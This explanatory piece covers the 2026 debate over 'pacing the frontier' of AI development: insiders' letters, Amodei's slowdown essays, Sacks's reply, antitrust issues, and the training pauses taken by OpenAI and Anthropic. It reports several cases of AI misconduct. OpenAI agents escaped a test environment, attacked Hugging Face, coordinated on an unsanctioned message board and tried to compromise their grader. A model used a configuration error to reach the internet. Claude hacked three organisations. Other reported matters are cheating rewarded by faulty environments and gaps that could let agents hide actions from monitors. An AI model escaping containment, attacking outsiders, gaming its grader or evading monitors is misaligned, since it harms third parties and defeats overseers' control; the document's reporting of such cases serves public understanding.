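Hadfield is an example of the person described in the second of the three tests, who opposes slowing down today but can consistently support preparation. Sawyer's reason addresses the fear that preparation makes a harmful pause more likely. He expects people who have studied the problem to do less damage than people who have not.

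Some of their fellow signatories did recommend a slowdown. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that "we must coordinate to slow down the race". David Clyde, who works on pretraining there, feared every path he could see that did not include a negotiated slowdown in the near future. Luke Bennett of Anthropic thought there was nothing to lose from slowing down collectively. *We Should Slow Down* (2026), written by someone who missed the chance to sign because of a holiday, supported the petition and argued that "we should pull back on the throttle a bit".

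Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Nolan that many of the signatories he had talked to "don't want a pause". This is consistent with what Gao and Clyde wrote, since both asked for slower development but not a stop. Only about 6% of the signatories had left comments, so the comments cannot show how opinion divides overall.

The disagreement between Gao and the other two, Hadfield and Sawyer, supports the distinction between preparing for a slowdown and recommending one. All three wanted the same tools, but they disagreed about whether anyone should use them soon. If the letter had been a disguised call for a slowdown, Hadfield and Sawyer would have had good reason not to sign it.

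But people disagree about what "pace" means and therefore what the tools should do. Grace Atwood of Anthropic wrote that slowing down meant redirecting more of the industry's effort to safety, not reducing the pace of research and development. This would require an auditor who can see how each company divides its staff and computing power. Carroll's option extends to an indefinite ban, which would require governments to find every large cluster of AI chips in the world. Lauren Deason of Meta signed the letter but asked for "much more clarity" on what the ability to pace meant. The signatories agree that somebody should start building the tools, but they have left others to decide what those tools should be.

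thezvi illustrates how an advocate of preparation can change his mind about timing without changing his mind about the tools. Before the Hugging Face break-in, he would have said that forcing every company to slow down was premature. Afterwards he thought OpenAI in particular might have to halt to fix serious problems with its models' behaviour. He supported laying the groundwork in both cases.

### Letting rivals know

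John Schulman, another co-founder of OpenAI and now chief scientist at Thinking Machines, thought the letter was useful even if the government ignored it, because it helped establish "common knowledge" that coordination might become necessary. Each signatory now knows what the others think, and knows that the others know it too. Jeff Klingner of Google wrote that coordination becomes possible once people at the labs in China and the United States see that the others all want to slow down too.

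In an assurance game, the main obstacle to stopping is doubt about whether rivals would stop too. The letter should have reduced that doubt only a little, because few of the signatories decide what their companies do. Of the first 1,134 signatories, 1,116 worked for Anthropic, OpenAI, Google or Meta, so an American executive would learn almost nothing from the letter about whether a Chinese laboratory would slow down.

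Schulman also wanted the companies to start designing the mechanisms themselves before the government became involved. Francesca Surraco of Anthropic instead wanted binding regulation immediately, because she thought the risks were too serious to leave to voluntary promises.

### The complaint that it was too mild

Nate Soares of MIRI thought the letter understated the danger. In a critique that thezvi reproduces, he went through the letter clause by clause, starting with its remark that a better future is not guaranteed. He wrote that experts disagree about whether AI's chance of destroying civilisation is 2–20% or above 90%. If engineers disagreed that way about a bridge, he argued, the authorities would close it immediately, and nobody would be impressed by a joint statement that the bridge could dramatically improve commutes.

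He liked the sentence about automated research outrunning human control. But he thought readers would take "emerging risks" to mean models that break out of test environments, while the signatories might mean machines that replace humanity. He also objected to the mention of security measures and oversight, because he thought neither could restrain a self-improving superintelligence.

Soares would have preferred the signatories to say that society may need "the option to stop before automated AI research accelerates out of control". MIRI wants a halt, but Soares was complaining about candour here. His wording is still about preparing for a halt and would not have committed anyone to recommending one.

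thezvi strongly agreed with that sentence but thought that the word "stop" would have lost a lot of signatories. In his view the vagueness was deliberate and correct, and security measures and oversight were necessary even if they were not sufficient. McCoy's comment suggests that he was right about the signatories.

The letter's vagueness is still a problem. An official who reads it learns that many insiders expect automated research to arrive soon and want some means of responding, but not whether they fear a wave of cyberattacks or the end of humanity. These dangers would justify very different degrees of intrusion into companies and data centres, so the signatories will have to be more specific if they want a legislature to pass anything burdensome.

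Readers of thezvi disagreed about whether the letter would have any effect. One, who sometimes speaks to policymakers, thought such letters were very useful because officials know they cannot judge the subject themselves, and a credible public statement makes it easier for them to justify acting. Another replied that employees' letters work when they pressure management, as when OpenAI's staff demanded that the board bring Altman back. This time, the second reader argued, the management of two companies already agreed, and the employees were trying to persuade a government that was very unwilling to give up control to international bodies.

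### The complaint that it was a power grab

Opponents of the letter feared what a government or a committee would do with the tools. *A Faction of AI Leaders Want to Outsource American Sovereignty* treated "international" as the crucial word. It predicted that the signatories themselves would staff the resulting committee, because experts who disagreed with the project would not want to join. It also compared the project to the Paris climate agreement, under which, by its account, the United States pledged immediate cuts while China let its emissions rise until about 2030.

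The letter does not propose a committee or any terms for a treaty. An agreement that bound only America would be bad for America, but negotiators who had reliable ways to check on China would be better able to refuse it. The point about staffing is harder to dismiss, because few people understand frontier training well enough to inspect it, and many of them work for the companies. Luke Drago of Thinking Machines, who signed the letter, shares part of this worry. He wrote that many proposals for a slowdown or pause put control of AI into a few hands, and he wanted to begin early because a mechanism invented in a crisis was sure to be bad.

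A related charge is regulatory capture, in which companies shape the rules to suit themselves. The AI Daily Brief listed it first among several criticisms it thought had merit. The Next Web described critics who saw the leading companies as trying to keep new rivals out, but noted that nobody had proved this motive. David Sacks accused Amodei and Altman of regulatory capture by name in September, as Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026) reported.

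Robert O'Callahan, a Google engineer who signed, answered such suspicions in a blog post, *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'* (2026). He wrote that he signed because he agreed with the statement, and that he believed everyone he knew who had signed was sincere. This is good evidence about motives, but a sincere person can still support rules that happen to help their employer. If everyone at the frontier has to slow down together, the leading companies keep their lead. The objection therefore deserves an answer when someone proposes a particular rule. It is weaker against research on how to measure and verify AI development, because governments could also use that research to restrain the leaders and leave smaller companies alone.

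The economist Christian Catalini asked why China would wait if American laboratories paced themselves. The signatories would presumably agree that it might not, since they asked for an international effort. O'Callahan said that the Chinese government has as much interest as anyone in keeping control of AI, and that the leading Chinese companies publish their models' weights, so outsiders would notice if they stopped publishing. But a Chinese company could continue to publish one model while secretly training a better one. O'Callahan conceded that a trustworthy agreement would be very difficult to build, but thought people had to try.

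Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, wrote of the companies, "They could just stop." This is a fair challenge to Amodei, who runs one of them. It has much less force against a pretraining engineer or a recruiter, who cannot stop a training run by resigning and may reasonably ask the government to do what they cannot.

### What governments have done since

The letter asked President Trump's administration to change its position. According to The Next Web, the administration had previously argued that international AI governance would handicap the United States against China. There were some early signs that the administration might listen. Altman said he had talked to White House officials about the need to pace AI as models became more capable, Axios reported. In Congress, Representative Ted Lieu connected the letter to a proposed bill for an AI kill switch.

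Several proposals already before the government dealt mainly with releases. Amodei had suggested an agency like the Federal Aviation Administration that could test frontier models and halt a dangerous release, and Hassabis wanted a body to review models before launch. Either would help against misuse by customers, but neither would directly control automated research with unreleased models, which is the danger the letter describes.

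In September, after a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel for communicating about AI incidents and a continuing dialogue with China about advanced AI. This was the closest thing to the international effort. MIRI recommends such a channel as one of the first steps, and it could prevent a misunderstanding after an incident like the Hugging Face attack. But the channel gives neither government a way to measure how fast the other's laboratories are progressing, or to check that they have slowed down.

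In the United States, outsiders did much of the detailed work. Within about a week of the letter, the AI Futures Project published its options for domestic regulation. It took "pacing the frontier" to mean moderating when AIs above a specified level of capability are developed in a given jurisdiction. This definition is more precise than anything in the letter and would allow one country to act alone. In November, Amodei was still outlining the federal law he wanted. METR's measurement of the pace at Anthropic depended on data that the company had agreed to supply.

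In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, thezvi wrote that many people had become far more alarmed as they learned how OpenAI's models had been able to communicate through a shared message board for months of training. On 4 September, three state legislators who had led the passage of AI safety laws, Scott Wiener of California, Alex Bores of New York and Daniel Didech of Illinois, asked every frontier laboratory to immediately establish a mutually agreed framework for pacing (New York State Assembly, 2026). According to the California State Senate's *Lawmakers Behind State AI Safety Laws Call For Industry-Wide AI Safety Pact*, they also wanted independent verification, and wanted the companies to hold back increasingly powerful models until safety research caught up.

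That is a recommendation to slow down, since the legislators thought safety research was already behind. They also addressed it to the companies, whereas the employees had asked the U.S. government for help.

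## September 2026: a call to slow down, and the reply that companies need no permission

In July 2026, Dario Amodei signed the employees' letter asking for tools to control the speed of AI development. He went further on 12 September in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writing that companies "must slow the pace" at which they improve their models, although nobody had yet built those tools.

David Sacks, who chairs President Trump's council of science and technology advisers, replied the next day that Amodei should go ahead. In his view the leading companies could slow down whenever they liked, without anyone's permission.

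### Amodei's two reasons

Amodei wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly through recursive self-improvement. He thought the pace could exceed people's ability to understand and control the results.

His other reason was the Hugging Face incident. In July, about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents escaped from the environment where the company was testing their hacking skills, and hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face's systems. *AI Pacing Agreements*, a guide for companies by the law firm Holland & Knight, reports that they exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unsanctioned message board and tried to compromise the system that was grading them.

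Amodei accepted that the incident hurt nobody and did little economic damage, but he worried about a later swarm of agents with the same tendencies and more ability. He thought such a swarm might, within 6 to 12 months, take over the whole internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He wanted every frontier company to act as if the incident had happened to it.

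Nathan Lambert, who writes the AI newsletter Interconnects, said on the ChinaTalk podcast that it was not surprising "that the model told to hack then hacks", especially when OpenAI had run a thousand copies on a very hard task without the usual safeguards. The writer Jasmine Sun replied that earlier warnings had been forecasts or had come from artificial tests, whereas this time a real company had been unable to control its own agents.

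Lambert's point explains why the agents were hacking, but not why they attacked an outside company or their own grader. Still, the incident is more direct evidence of weak containment at OpenAI than of excessive speed, and OpenAI could improve its containment without slowing down. The incident is a reason to slow down only when combined with Amodei's claim about acceleration, because if models are gaining abilities faster than companies can repair their safeguards, the next failure could be much worse.

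### Why he thought 2023 was too early

In 2023, Amodei thought a pause made little sense because he could not see what researchers would do with the extra time. Models then could not act coherently in the world or deceive people to any great extent, and studying their alignment was like experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. He now thinks researchers can learn so much from current models that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

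Researchers can keep learning from models that already exist, and Amodei thinks they have a large backlog to work through. This is a good answer to the objection that a pause would stop the learning it was supposed to allow. But next year's models will presumably be even more instructive than this year's, so the decision about when to slow down has to be based on his estimate of the danger.

### Three steps and a distant pause

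Amodei proposed three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order:

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Every frontier company gives outside evaluators continuing access like that of employees. They check whether it keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess its training methods as well as its finished models. Anthropic committed to this alone.
2. **Democratic coordination.** Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
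3. **Global coordination.** Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, taking seriously how hard compliance is to verify.

He added that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Companies would keep training models but take enough time to make them safe, and outsiders would confirm that they had done so.

The plan does include a possible pause, however. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* describes four ascending levels of possible agreement with China, from a ban on AI help with biological weapons to a full pause. The Indian Express reports that he thought a global pause unlikely because compliance would be extremely difficult to verify. His denial therefore applies to what he wanted companies to do in September and doesn't rule out a later pause.

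The level below a full pause is a jointly agreed "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement, which Amodei modelled on Cold War limits on strategic arms. The New Indian Express objects that satellites could count missiles, whereas a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks the same from outside as one where an AI is answering questions about recipes. A speed limit would need inspectors inside the companies.

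### Does this bear out the slippery slope?

Opponents of the July letter had feared that asking for tools would lead to a call to use them, and that happened within seven weeks. Amodei took his title from the letter and linked to it. Some of the other signatories, whose names had helped make "pacing the frontier" a respectable phrase, opposed slowing down. They have some reason to feel that he used their support for something they had not agreed to. The move from the letter to the call resembles the momentum Volokh describes, in which one success makes the next easier.

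But the order of events does not prove that the letter caused the essay. In Volokh's simplest mechanism, the first step makes the second easier to carry out, and that could not have happened yet because the tools did not exist. Anthropic had also written in June that slowing down would probably be good, if it could be done effectively. Amodei may already have leaned towards a slowdown when he signed the letter, which left the question open.

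His own explanation doesn't fit the dates perfectly either. OpenAI had disclosed its part in the attack a week before the letter, so news of the incident alone cannot explain why he asked only for tools in July and for a slowdown in September. More details came out on 26 August, when METR published its investigation. Sun, on ChinaTalk, recalled the letter as coming before the attack, which would make his explanation fit the dates better than it does.

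Some people who had not signed the letter moved in the same direction, which is a better test of its influence. *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026) called for a pacing framework on 3 September, nine days before Amodei's essay. It cited recent reports of AI agents plotting to cheat in tests and hacking real companies. Elon Musk endorsed the essay, although his company had been conspicuously absent from the letter. This suggests that the summer's events did more than the letter to change people's minds. The letter probably made a slowdown easier to recommend, but nobody can say what Amodei would have written without it.

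### "Go ahead"

In the post that Townhall reproduced, Sacks told Amodei and Altman, "You guys are the frontier." He wrote that their two companies had a duopoly by market share, revenue growth and model ability, and that they themselves claimed their lead was widening. He did not argue that the models were safe. He had not seen the unreleased ones, and he supported the decision to slow down if they were frightening enough to justify it.

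He then said the two men should stop pretending that they needed anyone's permission, a suspension of antitrust law "so you can form a cartel", or a system of regulatory approval that would override product liability. He also disputed METR's independence, because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff, and saw no need for its evaluators to police competitors behind the frontier.

Sacks also did not think the motive was purely altruistic. A company whose product enabled a damaging cyberattack could face enormous claims, and customers already avoided models that behaved unpredictably. After the Hugging Face incident, he considered it good business to give up some power for reliability. He thought slowing down would also allow a more intelligent debate about regulation than Senator Bernie Sanders offered with his demand to "shut it all down".

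He concluded with a test of the companies' sincerity. If they slowed down, they would earn goodwill for the next conversation about regulation. If they demanded their preferred rules as a condition of slowing down, it would look like blackmail, and people would know that this was an attempt at regulatory capture or "an election-season psyop".

Trump rejected the proposal for a different reason, since he did not want American companies to slow down at all. According to the New Indian Express, he called fear of AI a "hoax", said that "whoever wins AI, wins", and asked when an industry's leaders had ever sought regulation that would bankrupt them. The newspaper responded by citing the economist George Stigler, who had argued half a century earlier that industries generally acquire their own regulation. Stigler's argument supports Trump's suspicion of the companies' motives but undermines his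 assumption that the rules would ruin them.

### Who should set the pace?

Dave Karpf, who has written about technology executives' manifestos for years, shared some of Sacks's suspicions but wanted more government involvement. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026), he accepted that Amodei was sincere but thought his concern came second to his commercial ambitions, because Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's share offering. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) reported that OpenAI said it would not go public that year while it continued its safety work. Karpf trusted Altman much less than Amodei, so this may not have reassured him.

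Karpf's more specific objection was to the embedded evaluators. Amodei had compared them to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks, but the government requires those supervisors and backs them with the threat of heavy fines. Karpf expected evaluators at an AI company either to have their salaries funded by people invested in the company, or to earn far less than the staff beside them and eventually apply for jobs there. He thought they would end up like Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited the energy company Enron before Enron collapsed.

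The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* reports that Anthropic later hired the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator for $1 billion over five years. This makes the worry about money more concrete, because an evaluator with that much to lose has a reason to avoid offending its client.

In the September essay, Amodei called on governments to require evaluators at every frontier company. He wrote that regulation was the most effective way to pace them because it would cover companies unwilling to cooperate. Karpf therefore goes too far when he says that Amodei wants to trust the industry to regulate itself. But Karpf is right that a company can end a voluntary arrangement, and Anthropic had already withdrawn one pledge when keeping it became difficult.

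The state legislators, unlike Karpf, were willing to let the companies begin. They thought AI was moving faster than governments could, but stressed that their framework would not replace legislation. They agreed with Sacks that the companies should not wait for Washington, but wanted a joint plan rather than each company acting for itself, as Sacks preferred.

### How much could two companies slow the frontier?

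Sacks's argument depends on how far ahead the two leaders are. Suppose OpenAI and Anthropic are three months ahead of Google, and all three move at the same speed. If the leaders halve their speed, Google catches up after six months. If they stop completely, Google catches up after three. In both cases, the frontier is then three months behind where it would otherwise have been, and from then on it advances at Google's speed.

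Two companies acting alone can therefore delay the frontier by about the length of their lead. The delay might be somewhat longer, because followers may slow down when they have less to learn from the leaders. But Amodei wanted an extra year or two, and he puts the gap between American companies at no more than a few months. By 18 November, Google was claiming first place on one index of coding agents, which also counts against a lasting duopoly.

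If every American frontier company slowed down, the delay would likewise be limited to their lead over Chinese models, which Amodei says is rarely more than six to twelve months. That would also fall short of his goal or barely reach it. He therefore wanted tighter controls on AI chip exports and better protection against model theft, to widen the lead over three to five years and create room to negotiate. The Indian Express reports that he did not want American companies to slow down while Chinese laboratories were free to continue.

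Asking America to slow down is in tension with asking it to extend its lead. The New Indian Express cites the academic model, described earlier, of a race between two states in which the leader pauses while the laggard tries to overtake it. In the model, this situation ends when the laggard comes to see a catastrophe as worse, but not when its supply of chips is reduced. By the newspaper's count, Amodei gave three paragraphs to chips and one sentence to sharing information with Beijing about incidents. If the model is right, the sentence about sharing information deserved more attention.

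Slowing down can still help even if only one company does it. A company that delays a poorly controlled model avoids the accidents that model would have caused, whatever its rivals do. A delay of a few months would also be valuable just before a dangerous threshold. Sacks was right that the companies could do this much without help, but Amodei's own calculations show why he wanted more.

### What antitrust law forbids

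Antitrust law does not stop a company from deciding on its own to develop products slowly. But Holland & Knight warns that courts could see an agreement between competitors to pace development as a deal to restrict output or slow innovation, which raises significant problems under the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels. Existing exemptions for joint research only partly protect such agreements.

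Sacks's advice has this problem too. He wrote that the easiest way not to build superintelligence was "for you to agree not to build it". If OpenAI and Anthropic really have a duopoly, such an agreement between them would be easier to attack as a cartel than one between two small companies. He may have meant that each should decide separately, but then neither could rely on the other to hold back.

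Amodei asked for a waiver that would let competing laboratories discuss joint limits on the pace of development, according to *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026). By October, AI companies had approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad antitrust exemption, according to *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026). Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission, was the source of the phrase "moat-digging". He doubted the sincerity of companies that asked for more safety rules and an exemption at the same time, Law360 reported in *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) called the request "a ruse".

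Other officials thought the companies did not need permission. Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, invited any laboratory with a concrete concern to discuss it. Jonathan Kanter, who previously held the job, said that the law does not prohibit legitimate collaboration on safety and security. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* cites a 2014 government statement as a possible model. In it, the government told companies that they could share technical information about cyber threats with little antitrust risk, provided they did not exchange competitively sensitive information such as prices, output and strategic plans.

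That would cover a warning from OpenAI to Anthropic about how its agents had escaped, but not necessarily the agreement Amodei wanted on the pace of development, the capabilities of models or the timing of releases. Officials who say that safety cooperation needs no exemption are mostly answering a narrower request than his. In November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce was still asking contributors to *AI & Antitrust* (2026) whether the law should treat an agreement to slow down as ordinary safety cooperation.

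The companies could ask the Justice Department to review a specific plan before they carried it out. This would give them more certainty, though Holland & Knight also lists private lawsuits among the risks. The state legislators' framework would need this kind of federal help because the legislators wanted the laboratories to negotiate it jointly, and a state cannot waive federal antitrust law.

Companies can avoid much of the problem by making decisions separately and in public. Anthropic announced it would admit embedded evaluators whatever its rivals did, and Altman then said OpenAI would do the same. One company could announce a delay in the same way and hope others followed, although none would have promised to. The other solution is a law that sets the same limits for everyone, because companies would be obeying the government instead of making a deal with one another.

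### Amodei's answer in November

Amodei's main answer was legislation. By 30 November, when he published the second part of his essay, Anthropic had also postponed a training run and was adopting a short waiting period, so he had accepted in practice that a company could slow down alone. But he thought self-regulation was not enough, because one company that failed to comply could endanger the public. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, he wanted compliance to be compulsory, as it is in aviation and medicine.

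This is a good argument for a law, but a company should still do what it can before the law exists. Anthropic's 14-day waiting period is less than a quarter of the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants Congress to require. The difference shows roughly how much longer he is willing to wait if his rivals must wait too.

Amodei continued to call stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He gave three reasons: authoritarian states must not build AI first, AI has great benefits, and he believes it can be built safely. He added in brackets that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop".

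The two statements are compatible, because Amodei was rejecting a pause given what he believes now and describing what Anthropic would do if he believed otherwise. But in making the promise, he concedes Sacks's point that the company needs no permission. The promise also fits poorly with Anthropic's argument in June that pausing alone would only change who was in front. If AI could not be built safely, rivals might still try to build it, and by withdrawing Anthropic would ensure only that it did not cause the disaster itself.

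The condition is also very demanding. Someone who thought even careful developers had a one-in-three chance of failing would still believe safe AI was possible, so the promise, read literally, would not apply. Amodei may have meant something less strict.

His five principles for legislation would apply to frontier companies and leave smaller ones alone:

1. **Risk assessment.** Companies would assess alignment, monitoring and security whenever they began to train a new frontier model or use it internally, as well as before release. They would also report serious incidents.
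2. **Testing and auditing.** Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test models for dangers in biology, cybersecurity, loss of control and national security. Regulators could block the release, training or internal use of a model that posed an unacceptable risk.
3. **Embedded evaluators.** Every frontier company would have to admit them.
4. **A speed limit on self-improvement.** After training a much more capable model, a company would wait 60 to 90 days before using it to advance later frontier models, except for safety work. A qualified agency could extend the wait.
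5. **Pacing the frontier.** Regulators would block the training or deployment of models that passed certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. A qualified agency would set the thresholds, for which Amodei proposed no values.

Someone who opposes a slowdown today could still support the risk assessments and the evaluators, which would help prepare for one. The waiting period is closer to a recommendation to slow down, because it would apply to the next sufficiently capable model even if tests found nothing wrong. The fifth principle could be either preparation or a recommendation to slow down, depending on where the agency set the thresholds.

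Sacks had feared that the new rules would override product liability. Amodei replied that complying with them should not protect a company from liability, but he thought liability was not enough by itself. He seems right about the worst cases, because no court can make a company pay more than it owns, and compensation comes too late for the people harmed.

Brivael Le Pogam, an opponent of regulation who co-founded an AI video company, complained that Amodei had written pages about aligning AI and nothing about aligning the officials who would control it, as Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reported. This is a serious gap, since an agency that could set the thresholds and extend the waiting period would have great power over a few companies. Amodei's proposal to let states set stricter rules than the federal government guards against a regulator that is too lenient, but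 not one that is too strict.

Representative Greg Casar had the opposite complaint and wanted to ban AI "too powerful for humans to control". Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* notes that he and Sanders had proposed a bill to outlaw superintelligence permanently.

### OpenAI, Meta and Google by December

OpenAI's position was the closest to Anthropic's. Altman had said in September that he agreed on the need to pace frontier AI development, and that this had been a main topic of discussion at OpenAI for weeks. UA.News reported that he and Greg Brockman published their proposal for limits on superintelligence a few hours after Amodei's second essay. Their proposal would restrict how capable AI may become but, unlike Amodei's waiting period, not how quickly companies could reach that limit.

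Meta had said less about speed. In September, its chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, said the company was rapidly increasing the share of its work devoted to alignment. He believed that alignment "can be the gating factor for scaling as we get closer to the frontier", according to ANI's *Frontier AI slowdown debate intensifies as David Sacks urges voluntary action*. This implies that Meta might one day hold back a larger model until it was better aligned, but Wang did not promise a delay or say what would trigger one.

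Google's words and actions are harder to reconcile. Hassabis had endorsed Amodei's proposal in September, yet Google released four Gemini 4 frontier models between mid-October and 18 November. Logan Kilpatrick of Google had also said in September that the company was seeing "early signs of recursive self-improvement", which was Amodei's first reason for slowing down. The releases do not prove that Google was training its next model any faster, since a company can release several versions of finished work. But a rival deciding whether to slow down would have seen little evidence in them that Google was doing so.

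## Pauses and delays that companies made on their own in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both held back some work in 2026 without waiting for Google or anyone else. Their pauses were partial and mostly short, and both companies released new models between pauses. Exame's *Podemos perder o controle para a IA se corrida superar segurança* (2026) reports that OpenAI's Sam Altman wrote on 14 September that pacing did not mean stopping. He thought companies should first do what they could on their own, and would need governments most for international coordination.

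### OpenAI's halts in August

Immediately after the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI stopped running its frontier models in its research clusters on jobs that could execute code or use tools to reach the internet. It then reviewed the jobs one by one and restarted those it judged safe, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026).

A second reason to hold back arose on 7 August, when OpenAI said it could not rule out that its then-unreleased model Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company would slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards, as its Preparedness Framework required, and that it had voluntarily told the White House. OpenAI was therefore acting on a trigger it had set in advance. Training and evaluations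 that met its new security rules still went ahead, while many others waited until staff had moved them to safer systems.

On 18 August, OpenAI disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, the stage after pretraining in which a model practises tasks and a grader rewards it for doing them well. The pause covered the latest models OpenAI planned to release. The company wanted time to secure its research environments, test them with simulated attacks and extend its monitoring. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold while smaller runs, other research and product work continued. OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August, after introducing new safety and security requirements, but was still holding back some small experimental runs on 1 September.

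The new safeguards may slow OpenAI more than the pause did. OpenAI estimated that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models. If it had no spare chips, it would have to cut that work by a sixth, the equivalent of losing nearly nine weeks a year. This figure applies only to the monitored jobs, and research progress is not exactly proportional to computing power. Even so, safeguards like these can slow a company considerably without an announced pause.

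OpenAI decided for itself when its new requirements were good enough. It announced the two-week pause only after it had ended, too late for any rival willing to stop at the same time.

### Eleven days in September, and a shelved release

The August work did not fully solve the containment problem. In September, about three weeks after the large run restarted, a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI then paused training, evaluation and internal use of its most capable models. The pause did not cover work on weaker models.

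OpenAI resumed training and internal use on 1 October, 11 days after stopping, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, it had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments. The agents escaped from sandboxes (isolated test environments), moved between systems and reached the live internet, partly through previously unknown software flaws. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses they found. It said it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. This is limited reassurance because it does not rule out routes that are difficult to use, or easy to use but visible to the monitors.

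Outsiders had not confirmed that OpenAI was ready to resume training. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems in a pilot review earlier in the year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two organisations that it had patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the patches when they published their findings on 22 October.

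OpenAI announced the restart on 23 October, 22 days after it happened. A late announcement does little harm when a company pauses alone, but in a joint pause, a rival that kept to the agreement for three weeks after OpenAI had resumed would have much less reason to trust the next agreement.

On 30 November, Altman and Brockman described the September pause as a decision made at "real competitive cost" (NDTV Profit, *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question*, 2026). They added that OpenAI was making such decisions without knowing whether rival laboratories followed comparable standards. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) explains that they cited the competitive disadvantage to argue for common standards, under which a cautious company would not fall behind.

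They proposed basing those standards partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, and OpenAI decided to publish its own perplexity results over time. These results could give rivals some idea of how fast OpenAI's models are improving, though OpenAI would still be reporting them itself.

OpenAI halted the release of a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra, on 28 September, while the September pause was still in force. OpenAI's researchers had raised safety concerns, and the company said it needed to balance the model's greater capability against unauthorised behaviour, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. KTVU's timeline, published two months later, mentions no later release. This is the easiest of OpenAI's stops to verify, because anyone can check that a model is not on sale. It also has the least effect on the pace of research,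 because OpenAI could use the model internally once the wider pause ended.

### What Anthropic held back

Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported on 19 August that Anthropic credited its guardrails with preventing the misaligned behaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's, suggesting that it did not need one. Twelve days later, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic disclosed that it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and, for several weeks, paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments (the simulated settings in which a model practises tasks). That pause may have been under way when Anthropic made its earlier comments, depending on when it began.

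Anthropic had good reason to check its training environments. At the end of July, it had announced that Claude had hacked three organisations, which it found after reviewing 141,000 evaluation runs. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) reports that Amodei later admitted Anthropic had had incidents like OpenAI's, though less serious, and blamed them partly on imperfect filtering of broken training environments. A faulty environment can reward a model for cheating, so it makes sense to stop using the riskiest ones until staff have examined them.

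According to Tech Trenches, METR's researchers began working inside Anthropic on 12 August to measure how fast the company's models were improving. That is a different task from confirming which training environments were switched off.

The delay to pretraining followed in the autumn. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that Anthropic used the time to move staff to security and monitoring, and to find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that the company had already reassigned dozens of technical employees, mainly from teams that train and run its models, and was moving more than 100 others. It had also set up highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and was replacing outside software with its own.

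Anthropic's investors learned of the delay before the public did. Tech Trenches found it in the prospectus filed on 26 October, which listed among the risks to investors that Anthropic had recently put off pretraining a new model "for more than a month". A false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, so even this critic believes that Anthropic delayed something. Securities law is therefore a partial check on a listed company's claims about pauses. It deters the company from inventing a pause, but rivals still can't learn from the prospectus the exact dates or whether the security work was finished when training resumed.

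Anthropic has also postponed full internal use of one frontier model and paused the general release of new ones. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* quotes Amodei as saying these setbacks led to "costly delays". According to Tech Trenches, the release hold covers only some newer models and lasts until Anthropic improves the classifiers that detect misuse. The company released updated versions of Fable and Mythos on 9 November. Postponing internal use probably slowed research more than the release hold did.

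### How a waiting period works

Anthropic's 14-day rule is meant to interrupt recursive self-improvement at one point. During the wait, capabilities researchers have to keep using the previous model in their work. The wait also gives staff time to find problems in the new model before it influences the next one.

Each 14-day wait sets the company back by less than 14 days, because its researchers keep working with the old model. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a new model would let them work 25% faster. In 14 days with the old model, they do what would have taken 11.2 days with the new one, so the wait sets them back 2.8 days. If the new model would have doubled their speed, the wait sets them back seven days. The rule therefore has little effect while AI gives researchers modest help, and a larger effect as each new model speeds them up more.

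Alignment, security and other safety research is exempt from the two-week wait. Researchers have to use a new model to study its dangers, and making them wait would slow the work that the delay is supposed to make time for. The exemption also gives safety researchers the best model two weeks before their colleagues working on capabilities get it.

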